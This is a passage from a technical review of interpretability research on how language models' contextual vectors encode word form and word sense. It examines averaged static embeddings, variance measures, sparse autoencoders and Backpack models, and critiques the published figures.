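The BERT averages come from 500,000 sentences in total and the GPT-2 averages from 100,000. BERT-large scored higher than both older methods on every test, but GPT-2 scored lower than word2vec on three of the four. Giving BERT the word alone worked much worse than averaging over sentences.

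The best layer tended to be later when more sentences were used. On SimLex-999, it was layer 1 of BERT-large with 100,000 sentences, layer 6 with 500,000 and layer 15 with a million. This makes sense if later layers vary more with context, because averaging out that variation takes more sentences.

Gupta and Jaggi (2021), in *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models*, made a fairer comparison with word2vec. They trained and tuned skip-gram vectors with as many dimensions as BERT-base, using the same 1.28 billion words of Wikipedia from which they drew sentences for averaging. Skip-gram's mean score over five similarity tests was 0.541, and the best single layer of BERT reached 0.543, so averaging gave almost no advantage. RoBERTa did slightly better, at 0.560, but its best layer was layer 0, before attention has brought in any context.

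Another method by Gupta and Jaggi did better, scoring 0.603 with BERT and 0.629 with RoBERTa. They trained static vectors much as word2vec does when it predicts a word from its neighbors, but represented each sentence by the average of its contextual vectors. This average included the contextual vector of the word being predicted, so the static vectors could learn from the word's own uses as well as from its neighbors.

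The static vectors still fell well short of the models they came from. On six sentence classification tasks, the vectors distilled from BERT averaged 79.9% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for GloVe and 85.7% for BERT itself. Context doesn't account for the whole gap between BERT and its static vectors, because BERT also received further training on each task.

Researchers still use plain averages with larger models. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) averages each noun's contextual vectors over 50 sentences, for 5,000 nouns in eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A good word-similarity score for an average does not show how much of each contextual vector the average accounts for.

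### The 5% figure

The best-known estimate comes from Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, which examined ELMo, BERT-base and GPT-2. For each word, Ethayarajh put the contextual vectors from one layer into a matrix and found the single direction that best fits them all. The measure is

$$\text{maximum explainable variance} = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

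where $\sigma_i^2$ is the vectors' total squared length along the $i$-th best direction. A word with the same vector in every sentence would score 1.

The contextual vectors of all words lie in a narrow cone, and the direction they share can make one vector seem to explain a lot about any word. In GPT-2, the vectors for two random words have an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once we subtract their shared component, (10, 0).

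Ethayarajh therefore calculated the same measure for random words and subtracted the result. After the subtraction, the average was below 5% in every layer of all three models. The well-known 5% figure is a difference between two proportions, and that difference was negative for many words. Without the subtraction, the average was still below 5% for ELMo and BERT, but about 30% in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2.

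These unadjusted figures do not fit the formula. ELMo's input layer gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so the formula gives 100%, yet Ethayarajh reports less than 5% for all of ELMo's layers. In GPT-2's middle layers, two uses of the same word have an average cosine of at least 0.6, so the best direction should account for roughly 60% or more of the squared length, not the reported 30%.

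The figures would make more sense if the calculation measured variation around the word's average vector, as variance usually does. But that would subtract the average, which is the most natural candidate for a static vector, so a low score would show only that the word's uses do not vary mainly along one line.

A word can have such a score even when its senses are clearly separate. In the earlier invented example with 768 dimensions, the senses hardly overlapped along the direction between them, but that direction accounted for only about 3% of the variation.

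Ethayarajh concludes that the models do not simply give each word one of a finite number of sense vectors. This is right, since a word's vectors clearly differ even between uses of the same sense. Words like "the", "of" and "to" are better evidence for it, because their contextual vectors are among the most variable of all, though the words are not ambiguous in the way "bank" is. The variety of a word's contexts therefore seems to affect how much its vectors vary more than its number of senses does.

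Ethayarajh also used each word's best direction as a static vector and found that those from BERT's first layer beat GloVe on most benchmarks. On SimLex-999, they scored 0.315, against 0.194 for GloVe. But GloVe scored 0.371 on the same test in the experiments of Bommasani and colleagues, so the BERT vectors may have won mainly because Ethayarajh's GloVe baseline was weak.

*Everyone Was Right* (2026) avoids the problems with the 5% figure. It measures how much knowing the word reduces the error in predicting a token's vector, compared with always guessing the average over all tokens. The narrow cone does not inflate the result, because the overall average already includes the shared direction.

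At the deepest layer of six models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the word accounted for 19% to 38% of the squared error. The share was smaller in larger models of the same family. In one Pythia experiment, it fell from 22.4% with 160 million parameters to 18.8% with 1.4 billion. In the larger Pythia model, part of speech accounted for another 2.4%, and differences specific to a word in a particular part of speech accounted for 6.8%. Most of the rest came from context.

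### What remains of the input embedding

A word's average contextual vector differs from its input embedding because the layers can add similar content every time the word appears. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022) measured the direct contribution of the input embedding in BERT-base.

BERT complicates the simple running sum from the first section. After each attention or feed-forward step, it subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by learned factors and adds learned constants. Mickus and colleagues follow every earlier contribution through these later rescalings, so that the contextual vector is exactly

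$$h = i + a + f + b$$

Here $i$ comes from the input embedding (including position), $a$ from all the attention steps and $f$ from all the feed-forward steps. The last term, $b$, collects the learned constants and the subtracted means. To measure the importance of a term $t$, they use

$$\mu(t) = \frac{h \cdot t}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

The four importances add up to 1. A large term can still have low importance by this measure if the other terms cancel it. If $h$ is (10, 0) and the input term is (1, 3), the input term's importance is only 0.1, because the other terms cancel the 3.

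On text from the European Parliament, the input term dominated at first but fell to 0.045 in the last layer. The feed-forward term was at least 0.4 in most layers, while the attention term never averaged above 0.3. The constants made up as much as 0.23 of the output. They shift every token towards the same region, which probably helps create the narrow cone.

The 0.045 resembles Ethayarajh's 5% only by coincidence. The 0.045 covers only the embedding's direct contribution, not what later layers compute from it. If a feed-forward layer adds information about lending in response to "bank", all of that information counts towards $f$.

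Later layers may cancel the embedding. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) splits GPT-2 Medium's vectors into the token embedding, which has a length of about 3.1, and everything the layers have added. The length of the added part grows from 6.3 in layer 1 to 9.7 in layer 23, and its cosine with the embedding is about −0.35. If that cosine holds in layer 23, the added part has a component of about 3.4 pointing opposite to the embedding, slightly more than the embedding's length.

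*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* interprets this as a sign that context overwrites the word's identity. That may be true, but if GPT-2's embeddings all share a direction, the layers could be cancelling mainly that direction. Measuring the cosine again after subtracting the average embedding would help distinguish these explanations.

Mickus and colleagues also tested which terms carry information about senses. On SemCor, they assigned each occurrence the most common sense among the five nearest occurrences of the same word, and they also trained a small neural classifier. Choosing the most frequent sense would be right 57% of the time.

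| Terms used | Nearest neighbors | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 54.4% | 58.1% |
| Attention | 64.1% | 66.7% |
| Feed-forward | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| Constants | 55.4% | 57.3% |
| All four | 63.9% | 66.0% |
| All except feed-forward | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| All except input | 64.1% | 65.9% |

On word senses, the attention term alone does slightly better than the complete vector. For guessing hidden words, the feed-forward term does better than attention, at 53.8% versus 49.3%. Attention's lead on senses fits the idea that it brings in the clue from another word. But an attention head in a late layer also copies what earlier feed-forward layers computed at that other word, so the result doesn't show that attention disambiguates words by itself.

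Removing the input term changes almost nothing. The test compares only uses of the same word, which all start from the same embedding apart from position, so subtracting the embedding at the end removes very little that could distinguish them. The result is therefore not evidence about whether the word's stored vector helps the model find its sense. Testing that would require weakening the embedding's sense components before the layers run.

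### Same word or same meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa found that activations overlap more when two sentences share a word than when they share a meaning. They chose 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, each with two senses far apart in WordNet and at least five sentences per sense. They paired sentences that shared both the word and the meaning, only the word, only the meaning (through a synonym), or neither. For each pair, they compared the activations of the neurons inside the feed-forward layer at the word's last token.

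In all nine models, pairs that shared both were on average the most alike, and pairs that shared neither the least. Ait Hou and Hwa summarize the difference with the ratio

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{word}} - S_{\text{meaning}}}{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{neither}}}$$

where each $S$ is the average similarity in one of the four conditions. They call this the lexical contribution ratio, but it is not the word form's share of the similarity. If sharing the form adds $F$ and sharing the meaning adds $M$, then $R = (F - M)/(F + M)$, which is 0 when the two matter equally. The form's share, $F/(F+M)$, is $(1+R)/2$.

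| Model | $R$, first layer | $R$, last layer | Form's share, first layer | Form's share, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.74 | 0.29 | 87% | 65% |
| BERT-base | 0.66 | 0.21 | 83% | 60% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 96% | 64% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.26 | 96% | 63% |

Form therefore matters less in later layers, but it still matters more than meaning. ELECTRA, a bidirectional model, is an exception to the decline, since its $R$ falls to 0.25 in layer 6 and then rises to 0.54 in the last layer. In the largest model, Llama-2-70B, $R$ averages 0.45 over all layers.

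The shares depend on the assumption that the two effects add together. Ait Hou and Hwa report that the departure from addition was below 0.04 in every model, which they consider small. But in Llama-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared only the word and 0.076 for pairs that shared only the meaning, so an error of nearly 0.04 would be almost as large as the difference of 0.041.

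The choice of pairs probably also favors form. WordNet's synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, which lowers the similarity in the condition that should isolate meaning. In left-to-right models, a word's activation can't reflect clues that come after it, so its two senses look more alike than they should. Both problems make the exact shares uncertain.

In the 12-layer models, fewer than 1% of neurons separated the two senses strongly, with average activations more than two standard deviations apart. To test whether such neurons affect predictions, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of 142 GPT-2 neurons with their averages and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

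Disabling neurons selective for the second sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the first. Disabling neurons selective for the first sense raised perplexity by only 0.55 on sentences with the first sense. Disabling random neurons lowered perplexity on those same sentences by 0.64, a larger change, so only the result for the second sense clearly exceeds the effect of disabling random neurons.

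Ait Hou and Hwa call a neuron sense-blind if its average activations for a word's two senses differ by less than half a standard deviation. Together, such neurons can still distinguish the senses. On the 20 nouns from Loureiro and colleagues' test, a classifier that used only GPT-2's sense-blind neurons chose the right sense 83.6% of the time, compared with 88.3% using all neurons and 89.8% using the most selective quarter of them.

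### Removing the word-form directions

Ait Hou and Hwa also tried to remove word form from the activations. For each of 62 words, they subtracted a synonym's average activation from the word's average activation. They then found the main directions among these 62 differences and removed those directions from all activations. The table shows the gap between pairs that share only the word and pairs that share only the meaning.

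| Directions removed | Gap in GPT-2 Small | Gap in Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.097 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.062 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.033 |
| 50 | −0.028 | −0.032 |

Removing 20 directions reduces the gap by 61% in GPT-2 and 66% in Pythia. Ait Hou and Hwa report this reduction as 37% to 51%, but those percentages describe the fall in $R$. Removing 50 directions, at most 1.6% of the dimensions, reverses the gap.

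The changes they report for the two kinds of pairs also seem to have the wrong signs. They say that removing 50 directions from GPT-2 raised similarity by 0.031 for the same word and lowered it by 0.116 for synonyms, which would widen the gap. Swapping the signs gives exactly the gap in the table, so removing the directions probably mainly made synonyms more similar.

We would expect this, because the removed directions were chosen to separate words from their synonyms. Since 62 differences can span at most 62 directions, removing the 50 main ones leaves little of them. If the test used the same words, the result is weak evidence that the model keeps word form in general in a small part of its space. Testing the same 50 directions on other words would show whether it does.

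### Autoencoder features that ignore the sense

Word form also affects sparse autoencoder features. Ait Hou and Hwa looked at features that were active in more than 30% of a word's sentences in either sense. The share that responded about equally to both senses was 18% to 33% in five layers of GPT-2 and 19% to 36% in Pythia-410M. A dictionary four times as large did not consistently reduce the share, which rose from 18% to 22% in layer 8 of GPT-2 and fell from 29% to 26% in layer 11.

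They interpret such features as responses to word form, but a feature can respond similarly to a word's different senses without identifying the word. Their main example responds similarly to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it doesn't identify which of those words is present. A feature for nouns, or for the start of a sentence, would also respond similarly to both senses.

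The 18% to 36% range is therefore an estimate of the share of active features that fail to distinguish two senses, not the share that represent word form. Individual features may also be misclassified, because each sense had only about ten sentences on average.

### Why the percentages differ

In this invented example, a word accounts for 5%, 20% or 70% of the same vectors, depending on the measure. The average over all tokens is zero, and every contextual vector has a squared length of 100. The word form contributes 17, the current sense contributes 7, and the rest of the sentence contributes 76, which is spread evenly over 768 dimensions. Exact synonyms share the sense part. The three parts are at right angles to each other. The word has two equally common senses, and the vector parts for these senses are also at right angles.

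The word's average vector keeps all 17 units from the form but only 3.5 of the 7 from the sense, because the two senses partly cancel. Guessing this average instead of zero therefore reduces the squared error by 20.5%, leaving 79.5 units of variation around the average. The direction between the two senses accounts for about 3.6 of those units, or 4.5%. Two uses of the word have a cosine of 0.24 in the same sense and 0.17 in different senses, and the word has a cosine of 0.07 with an exact synonym. Form thus accounts for 17/24, or 71%, of the similarity between two uses in the same sense.

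| Measure | Published result | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Best single direction (Ethayarajh) | under 5% | 4.5% |
| Reduction in error from knowing the word (*Everyone Was Right*) | 19–38% | 20.5% |
| Form's share of similarity (Ait Hou and Hwa) | 65–87% in GPT-2 Small | 71% |

(The first row assumes that Ethayarajh measured variation around the word's average, and the example leaves out the subtraction for random words.)

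The published measurements also come from different models and from different parts of those models. Ait Hou and Hwa compared neurons inside the feed-forward layers, while the other two studies used the vectors that pass between layers. The example shows only that the three studies' percentages don't have to conflict.

The input embedding's importance of 0.045 in BERT is consistent with this. The 17 units that the example assigns to word form could lie along the input embedding, or the layers could add them along another direction, the same one each time the word appears. In the second case, they would be present in every context but would not count as the embedding's direct contribution. The part of "bank" that stays the same in every sentence can therefore include content that was not in its input embedding.

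## Sparse dictionaries learned from contextual activations

Averages and similarities give rough estimates of how much a word's form, its sense and the rest of the sentence contribute to a contextual vector, but they do not separate these contributions within a single vector. Sparse coding might separate them, since it split the static vector for "tie" into components for clothing and football. Several groups have applied it to contextual vectors, hoping to find components that are active only when a word has a particular sense.

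### One dictionary for all layers of BERT

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) fitted a single dictionary to the vectors from every layer of the 12-layer BERT-base. They used one dictionary for all layers because each layer adds to a running sum, so a component that appears early should still be there later. As in the static dictionary of Zhang and colleagues, no coefficient can be negative. A penalty on the sum of the coefficients keeps most at zero, and frequent words get less weight so that "the" and "a" do not dominate the result.

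They call the learned directions *transformer factors*. Factor 30 is most active on the word "left". At layer 0, its strongest examples include a man who left his family, the left wing of a party and a robe held by the left hand. At layer 2, most of the strongest examples use "left" as a verb, and at layer 4 all of them do. The senses must be mixed at layer 0 because BERT gives every "left" the same input embedding apart from its position.

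To check this on labeled text, Yun and colleagues used the Brown corpus, which marks each word's part of speech. A classifier given only the activation of factor 30 at layer 4 identified the verb uses of "left" with an F1 of 96.5. BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech scored 96.3, and an older tagger scored 94.1. The classifier had an easier task, because it only had to learn a cutoff for one word, while the taggers learned to label every word. Still, a single direction clearly separates the verb from the other uses.

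Separating a verb from an adjective or noun is easier than separating two senses of a noun, as Ma and colleagues found for homonyms. Factor 30 also does not isolate one sense of the verb. Yun and colleagues describe it as "leaving, exiting", but in three of the 15 examples they list for layer 4, "left" means something else: a will left everything to a son, an author left a story unfinished, and a government left thousands of people unemployed.

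The factors for nouns separate senses less cleanly. Yun and colleagues label factor 16 as "park" used as a name, but its examples include a theme park and the Central Park Zoo as well as the band Linkin Park and people called Park. They label factor 33 as light that makes things visible, but it is also active on a light-brown car and a light-industrial building.

### A component can fade when nothing is removed

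Factor 30 is present in every "left" at the start, and a few layers later it is strong only where "left" is a verb. This looks like selection, but a model that only adds content can produce the same pattern.

Suppose the dictionary contains the directions $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0.71, 0.71)$, and every "left" starts as $(1, 0)$. The layers don't change the verb uses, but they add $(0, 1)$ to the spatial uses, which become $(1, 1)$. The only way to write $(1, 1)$ with $A$ and $B$ is $1.41B$. The coefficient of $A$ is therefore 1 for the verb uses and 0 for the spatial uses, which separates them perfectly. The first coordinate of the spatial uses is still 1, so the zero coefficient doesn't mean that the model deleted $A$ from them.

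A dictionary describes the vectors that the layers produce, but different computations can produce the same vectors. To tell whether the model removed something, one would have to compare the vectors themselves along a fixed direction or measure what each layer added.

Dictionaries can give better evidence of construction when a factor represents something that no single word could store. Factor 13 is active on unit conversions in parentheses, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". None of its 200 strongest activations fit this pattern at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. The input embeddings of "inches" and of a parenthesis can't indicate a conversion, so BERT must construct this representation from the combination of tokens, although it represents a sentence pattern and not a word sense.

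### Sparse autoencoders

Most recent work uses sparse autoencoders, which find the coefficients in a single step instead of searching for the best combination for each vector. In the version used by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, an encoder turns a contextual vector $x$ into feature activations $f$, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

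$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the columns play the role of atoms. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.

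Minegishi and colleagues tested whether the features distinguish word senses, using 1,112 pairs of sentences from the WiC test. The sentences in each pair share a word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest, as with astronauts walking in outer space and the space between someone's teeth. For each sentence, they found the feature with the highest activation at the word. They counted the answer as "same" if this feature was the same in both sentences, and "different" otherwise.

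Guessing gives 50% accuracy. With autoencoders trained on layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, accuracy rose from 60.1% with 6,144 features to 66.7% with 49,152. Doubling the number of features from there lowered accuracy slightly, to 65.8%. The study also tested publicly available autoencoders for three models.

| Model | Accuracy | Same feature when the meaning is the same | Different feature when the meaning differs |
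|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66% | 94% | 38% |
| Pythia-70M | 51% | 72% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 74% | 30% |

In GPT-2, the strongest feature changed in 38% of the pairs with different meanings but in only 6% of those with the same meaning, so it depends on the sense to some extent. In Gemma, the figures were 30% and 26%, which is hardly any difference. Gemma is larger and newer than GPT-2 and is unlikely to be worse at telling word senses apart, so its result is probably due more to the autoencoder or the test than to the model.

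### Activation functions, layers and components

Minegishi and colleagues also replaced ReLU with two alternatives that usually give a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. The table gives F1 scores, with "same" as the positive answer. The last row gives the score for always answering "same".

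| Activation function | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.762 | 0.751 |
| JumpReLU, two settings | 0.659–0.667 | 0.614–0.620 |
| TopK, three settings | 0.617–0.655 | 0.599–0.632 |
| Always "same" | 0.667 | 0.667 |

They rank ReLU first, JumpReLU second and TopK third. The order of JumpReLU and TopK means little, because neither ever does better than always answering "same", and at layer 6 the best TopK setting beats JumpReLU. ReLU's lead may also be smaller than it looks. At layer 4 it finds 90% of the "same" pairs with an accuracy of about 66%, which would give an F1 of about 0.73 rather than 0.762.

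None of these dictionaries is very sparse. For a vector with 768 dimensions, the ReLU version has 531 active features and the sparsest TopK version has 96, whereas Arora and colleagues allowed five atoms per word.

To locate where GPT-2 separates senses, Minegishi and colleagues measured *specificity*, the share of pairs with different meanings in which the strongest feature differs. It rose from about layer 6 onward. Within layer 4, it was higher for the output of attention than for the output of the feed-forward layer or the running sum. They conclude that deeper layers and attention help distinguish senses.

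Specificity alone is weak evidence for this, because it also rises when the strongest feature changes arbitrarily. Minegishi and colleagues point out that features activated at random would have a specificity of almost 1. Attention had the highest specificity but the lowest F1, as we would expect if its strongest feature were less stable. With 24,576 features, accuracy fell from 65.9% at layer 4 to 63.7% at layer 6. Reconstruction error also grows with depth, so the dictionaries for deeper layers may just be noisier.

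### Is the strongest feature a fair test?

Suppose "bank" activates a word-form feature at 5 in every sentence, a money feature at 3 in financial sentences and a river feature at 3 in the others. The money and river features separate the two senses perfectly, but the strongest feature is always the word form, so the test would count every pair with different meanings as a failure. This could easily happen in practice, since Ait Hou and Hwa found that sharing a word affects activations more than sharing a meaning. GPT-2's results, 94% in one column and 38% in the other, are what a dominant word-form feature would produce.

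The test can also fail in the opposite direction. If a feature for news reports is strongest in one sentence and a feature for fiction is strongest in the other, the program outputs "different" even if the word has the same sense in both. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may be unrelated to the word's meaning, and suggest comparing all active features instead.

Another experiment compared whole sets of activations. For pairs with different meanings, the cosine distance was larger between the two sets of autoencoder features than between the original vectors. But the original vectors in GPT-2 all point in similar directions, and a sparse code may move any two vectors apart. To show that the increase is specific to pairs with different meanings, the experiment would need the same measurement on pairs with the same meaning.

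The tokens that the features promote in the model's predictions only sometimes fit the word's sense. For "space" meaning outer space, the strongest feature promotes "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", and for "space" meaning the gap between teeth, the strongest feature promotes "occupied" and "vacated". For "ball" meaning a dance, the top tokens are "oons", "istics" and "oon", which complete words such as "balloons" and "ballistics", so this feature appears to represent the word's letters rather than its meaning.

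The 67% score is therefore a poor measure of how well sparse features as a whole separate senses. Berend's method, which used all the active directions, did slightly better than ordinary centroids on BERT.

### Topics in static vectors, words in activations

The atoms from static vectors and the features from activations tend to be different kinds of things.

| | Static vectors | Contextual activations |
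|---|---|---|
| Training data | One vector per word | One vector per occurrence |
| Typical item | A topic shared by many words | A word, or a word in one kind of context |
| Example | Clothing, for "tie" and "trousers" | "Left" as a verb |
| Larger dictionary | Repetitive atoms | More specific features |

Much of the difference comes from the training data. In a table of static vectors, "left" is one entry among tens of thousands. An atom used only for "left" improves the reconstruction of just that vector, so a small dictionary is better used on atoms that many words share. In running text, "left" may occur thousands of times, and a feature reserved for it improves the reconstruction each time.

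Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate in *Tokenized SAEs* that 35% to 45% of the features in a widely used set of GPT-2 autoencoders mainly reconstruct common single tokens. For common pairs of tokens, the figure is almost 70%. They fed the model each token by itself and recorded which features became active. At layer 8, about a quarter of the features did not respond to any single token. Some of these did not respond even to common sequences of up to six tokens, and those seemed to have more interesting meanings.

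Other studies find many features that activate mostly on particular tokens. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked features had more than half of their activation on 30 tokens, depending on the model, layer and data. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) attributes the bias toward surface features to the training goal of reconstructing the vector at each token separately.

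Frequency may not be the only cause, because Zhang and colleagues also sampled common words more often and still found mostly topics. A common word also has many different contextual vectors, and describing how they vary takes several directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023) found more than a hundred features in a one-layer model that respond mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text. One was active in mathematical prose and made words like "denominator" and "remainder" more likely. In a larger dictionary, a narrower feature for machine learning texts raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier".

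These features distinguish contexts in which different words are likely to follow, not a hundred senses of "the". For a word like "bank", such contexts may or may not match its senses. In a dictionary of only 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found features that were active on every instance of a token. Larger dictionaries split these into several features for the same token in different contexts. The number of groups therefore depends partly on the person who chooses the dictionary size, as it depends partly on the person doing the sorting among Kilgarriff's lexicographers.

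Some contextual features still represent shared topics. Factor 47 in BERT, for example, is active on "plant", "tree" and "trees". It is also active on the verb in "plant a tree", so it combines two senses of "plant" that share a topic, much as a static atom would.

A feature for a single token is also weak evidence of what the model has learned, because Heap and colleagues found such features in Pythia models with random weights too. Features became less concentrated on single tokens in deeper layers only in the trained models. A feature that separates the verb "left" from the direction is therefore more informative than one active on every "left".

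### A fixed vector for each token

Dooms and Wilhelm reduced the number of single-token features by giving the autoencoder a table with one fixed vector $v_t$ for each token $t$:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}} + v_t$$

The table supplies the part of the activation that is the same whenever the token appears, so the features can specialize in the rest. Each $v_t$ is initialized from the token's activation without any context, then adjusted during training.

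In GPT-2 Small, this design matched the reconstruction of ordinary autoencoders with about 25% fewer active features, and fewer than 5% of its features responded to any single token. At layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction raised its prediction error by 4.5%, compared with 7.6% for an ordinary autoencoder. In a blind rating of 20 features per autoencoder, the new features seemed more complex, although Dooms and Wilhelm caution that the sample is small.

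The improvement shows that a static part for each token is still useful deep inside the network, which agrees with the earlier finding that a word accounts for a good share of its contextual vectors. But $v_t$ belongs to one layer and, like a word's average contextual vector, can include content that earlier layers add every time the token appears, so it is not the same as the input embedding.

This kind of autoencoder might also do better on the sentence pairs of Minegishi and colleagues. The table would hold the word form, so the strongest remaining feature would be more likely to reflect the sense.

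### Matching features between layers

BERT's dictionary was shared across layers, which let researchers follow one factor through the network. Most autoencoders cover only one layer, so researchers have to match features between layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) does this by comparing the features' directions, without running any text through the model. The matching became harder when more than about 100 features were active at once.

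Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, used the same idea to trace where features come from. They took a feature of the running sum after a layer of Gemma 2 2B and looked for the most similar feature in the running sum before the layer, the attention output and the feed-forward output. If only the earlier running sum has a close match, the layer has probably passed the feature on unchanged. If only the attention or feed-forward output has one, the feature may be new. If the earlier running sum and either output both have one, the layer has probably modified an existing feature.

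Laptev and colleagues checked these categories by recording which matching features were active at the same time. The origins of features were least clear in layers 0 to 5. After layer 18 of 26, fewer features came from the feed-forward layer and more came from the previous layer. They also removed a matching earlier feature to see whether the later one switched off. This worked much better with the closest match than with a random choice from the five closest, so the similarity of two directions is some evidence of a causal link.

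Sorting a layer's features into those it passes on and those that are new does not separate selection from construction. A layer may pass on a money feature that attention copied from "loan" two layers earlier, and a feature that looks new may be an old component represented in another direction.

Matching features across more layers would be a closer test of selection, which requires the content to be there from the start. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) matches features from the first layer directly to the last and reports more similar pairs than earlier methods. A language model described each feature, and the accuracy score depends on whether a language model judged the descriptions of two matched features to be similar. Two features could both be described as "finance" even if one is active on the word "bank" and the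 other on any word in a sentence about loans.

Even the features of a single layer can vary between dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that two autoencoders can behave similarly without having found the same features. A claim that GPT-2 has a feature for one sense of "bank" should therefore hold across several dictionaries. Neurons in feed-forward layers are an alternative to autoencoder features. Aryaman Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely.

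### Changing a feature

If a model uses a sense feature to interpret a word, changing the feature should change the interpretation. There seems to be no published test of this for ambiguous words. The nearest result for neurons is Ait Hou and Hwa's experiment with sense-selective neurons in GPT-2, which had a clear effect for only one of the two senses tested.

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) tested something similar by giving familiar words temporary meanings. In one example, the prompt redefines "doctor" to mean "forest", and the distractor is "hospital", which is related to the usual meaning. A control prompt replaces "doctor" with a word that has little meaning of its own. In all 11 model settings, the usual meaning made the new definition harder to follow, and the interference was larger when the model had a stronger ordinary preference for the distractor.

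The researchers then copied activations from the control prompt into the prompt with "doctor". Copying them at the redefined word, at "forest" in the definition and at the later question removed nearly all of the interference. Using the activation at "forest" from a different item removed less of the interference in every case tested. The new meaning thus depends on content from the definition, which no stored sense of "doctor" contains, and the stored meaning still interferes with it. Because the experiment replaced whole activations, it does not show which components carried either meaning.

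Experiments on individual features show why a test for word senses would need careful controls. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that what a feature appears to represent does not determine the effect of changing it, and compares the effects of the same feature in different contexts. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three features together and found that the model's answers to unrelated tasks collapsed into placeholder text. Suppressing any one of the three at the same strength did not cause this collapse, and random changes of the same size did not cause the same damage.

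If a model misreads "bank" after someone suppresses its money features, it may have lost more than the financial sense of the word. The test should also include sentences about rivers, and sentences about money that do not contain "bank". Even if only the financial reading of "bank" changed, this would show that the model uses those features, but not that they came from the stored vector for "bank". Testing whether context selects a sense already stored in that vector would require changing the input embedding instead. The invented word "blick" could replace "bank" in the same sentences as a comparison.

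## Whether reweighting fixed sense vectors is enough

Clusters, averages and dictionaries provide little evidence about whether context selects a word's meaning or constructs it. Researchers can get better evidence by building a language model that can only reweight stored vectors and measuring how well it predicts text. If it predicts as well as an ordinary transformer, reweighting may be enough, although the ordinary transformer could still work differently.

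### The Backpack model

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave each token in the vocabulary 16 fixed vectors, which they call sense vectors. A transformer processes the text, but only to compute weights. The model then predicts the next token from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the tokens so far:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i}\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{16} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

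Here $C(x_j)_\ell$ is the $\ell$-th sense vector of the token at position $j$, and $\alpha_{\ell i j}$ is its weight at position $i$. The score of each possible next token is a linear function of $o_i$. So "bank" has the same 16 sense vectors in every sentence, and context changes only their weights.

The weights cannot be negative, and those for each sense number sum to 1 across the words in the text. Putting more weight on sense 3 of "bank" therefore leaves less for sense 3 of "river" and "the", but does not reduce the weight available for the other senses of "bank". To give sense 3 of "bank" no weight, the model has to put that weight on sense 3 of other words.

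The sense vectors are learned from ordinary text, without a dictionary, and do not match dictionary senses. Hewitt and colleagues say they are not word senses in the traditional meaning of the term. For "science", one vector favors "fiction" and "denial", another "replication" and "citation", and another "religion". Vectors with the same number tend to play similar roles across words. Sense 3 favors likely next tokens, such as "cutter" after "pizza", and sense 12 favors related words, such as "delicious" for "tasty".

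The table shows perplexity on web text for three Backpacks and for transformers of the same size as the ones inside them.

| Size of the transformer | Backpack | Transformer alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters | 31.5 | 34.4 |
| 70 million | 23.5 | 24.5 |
| 124 million | 20.1 | 20.2 |

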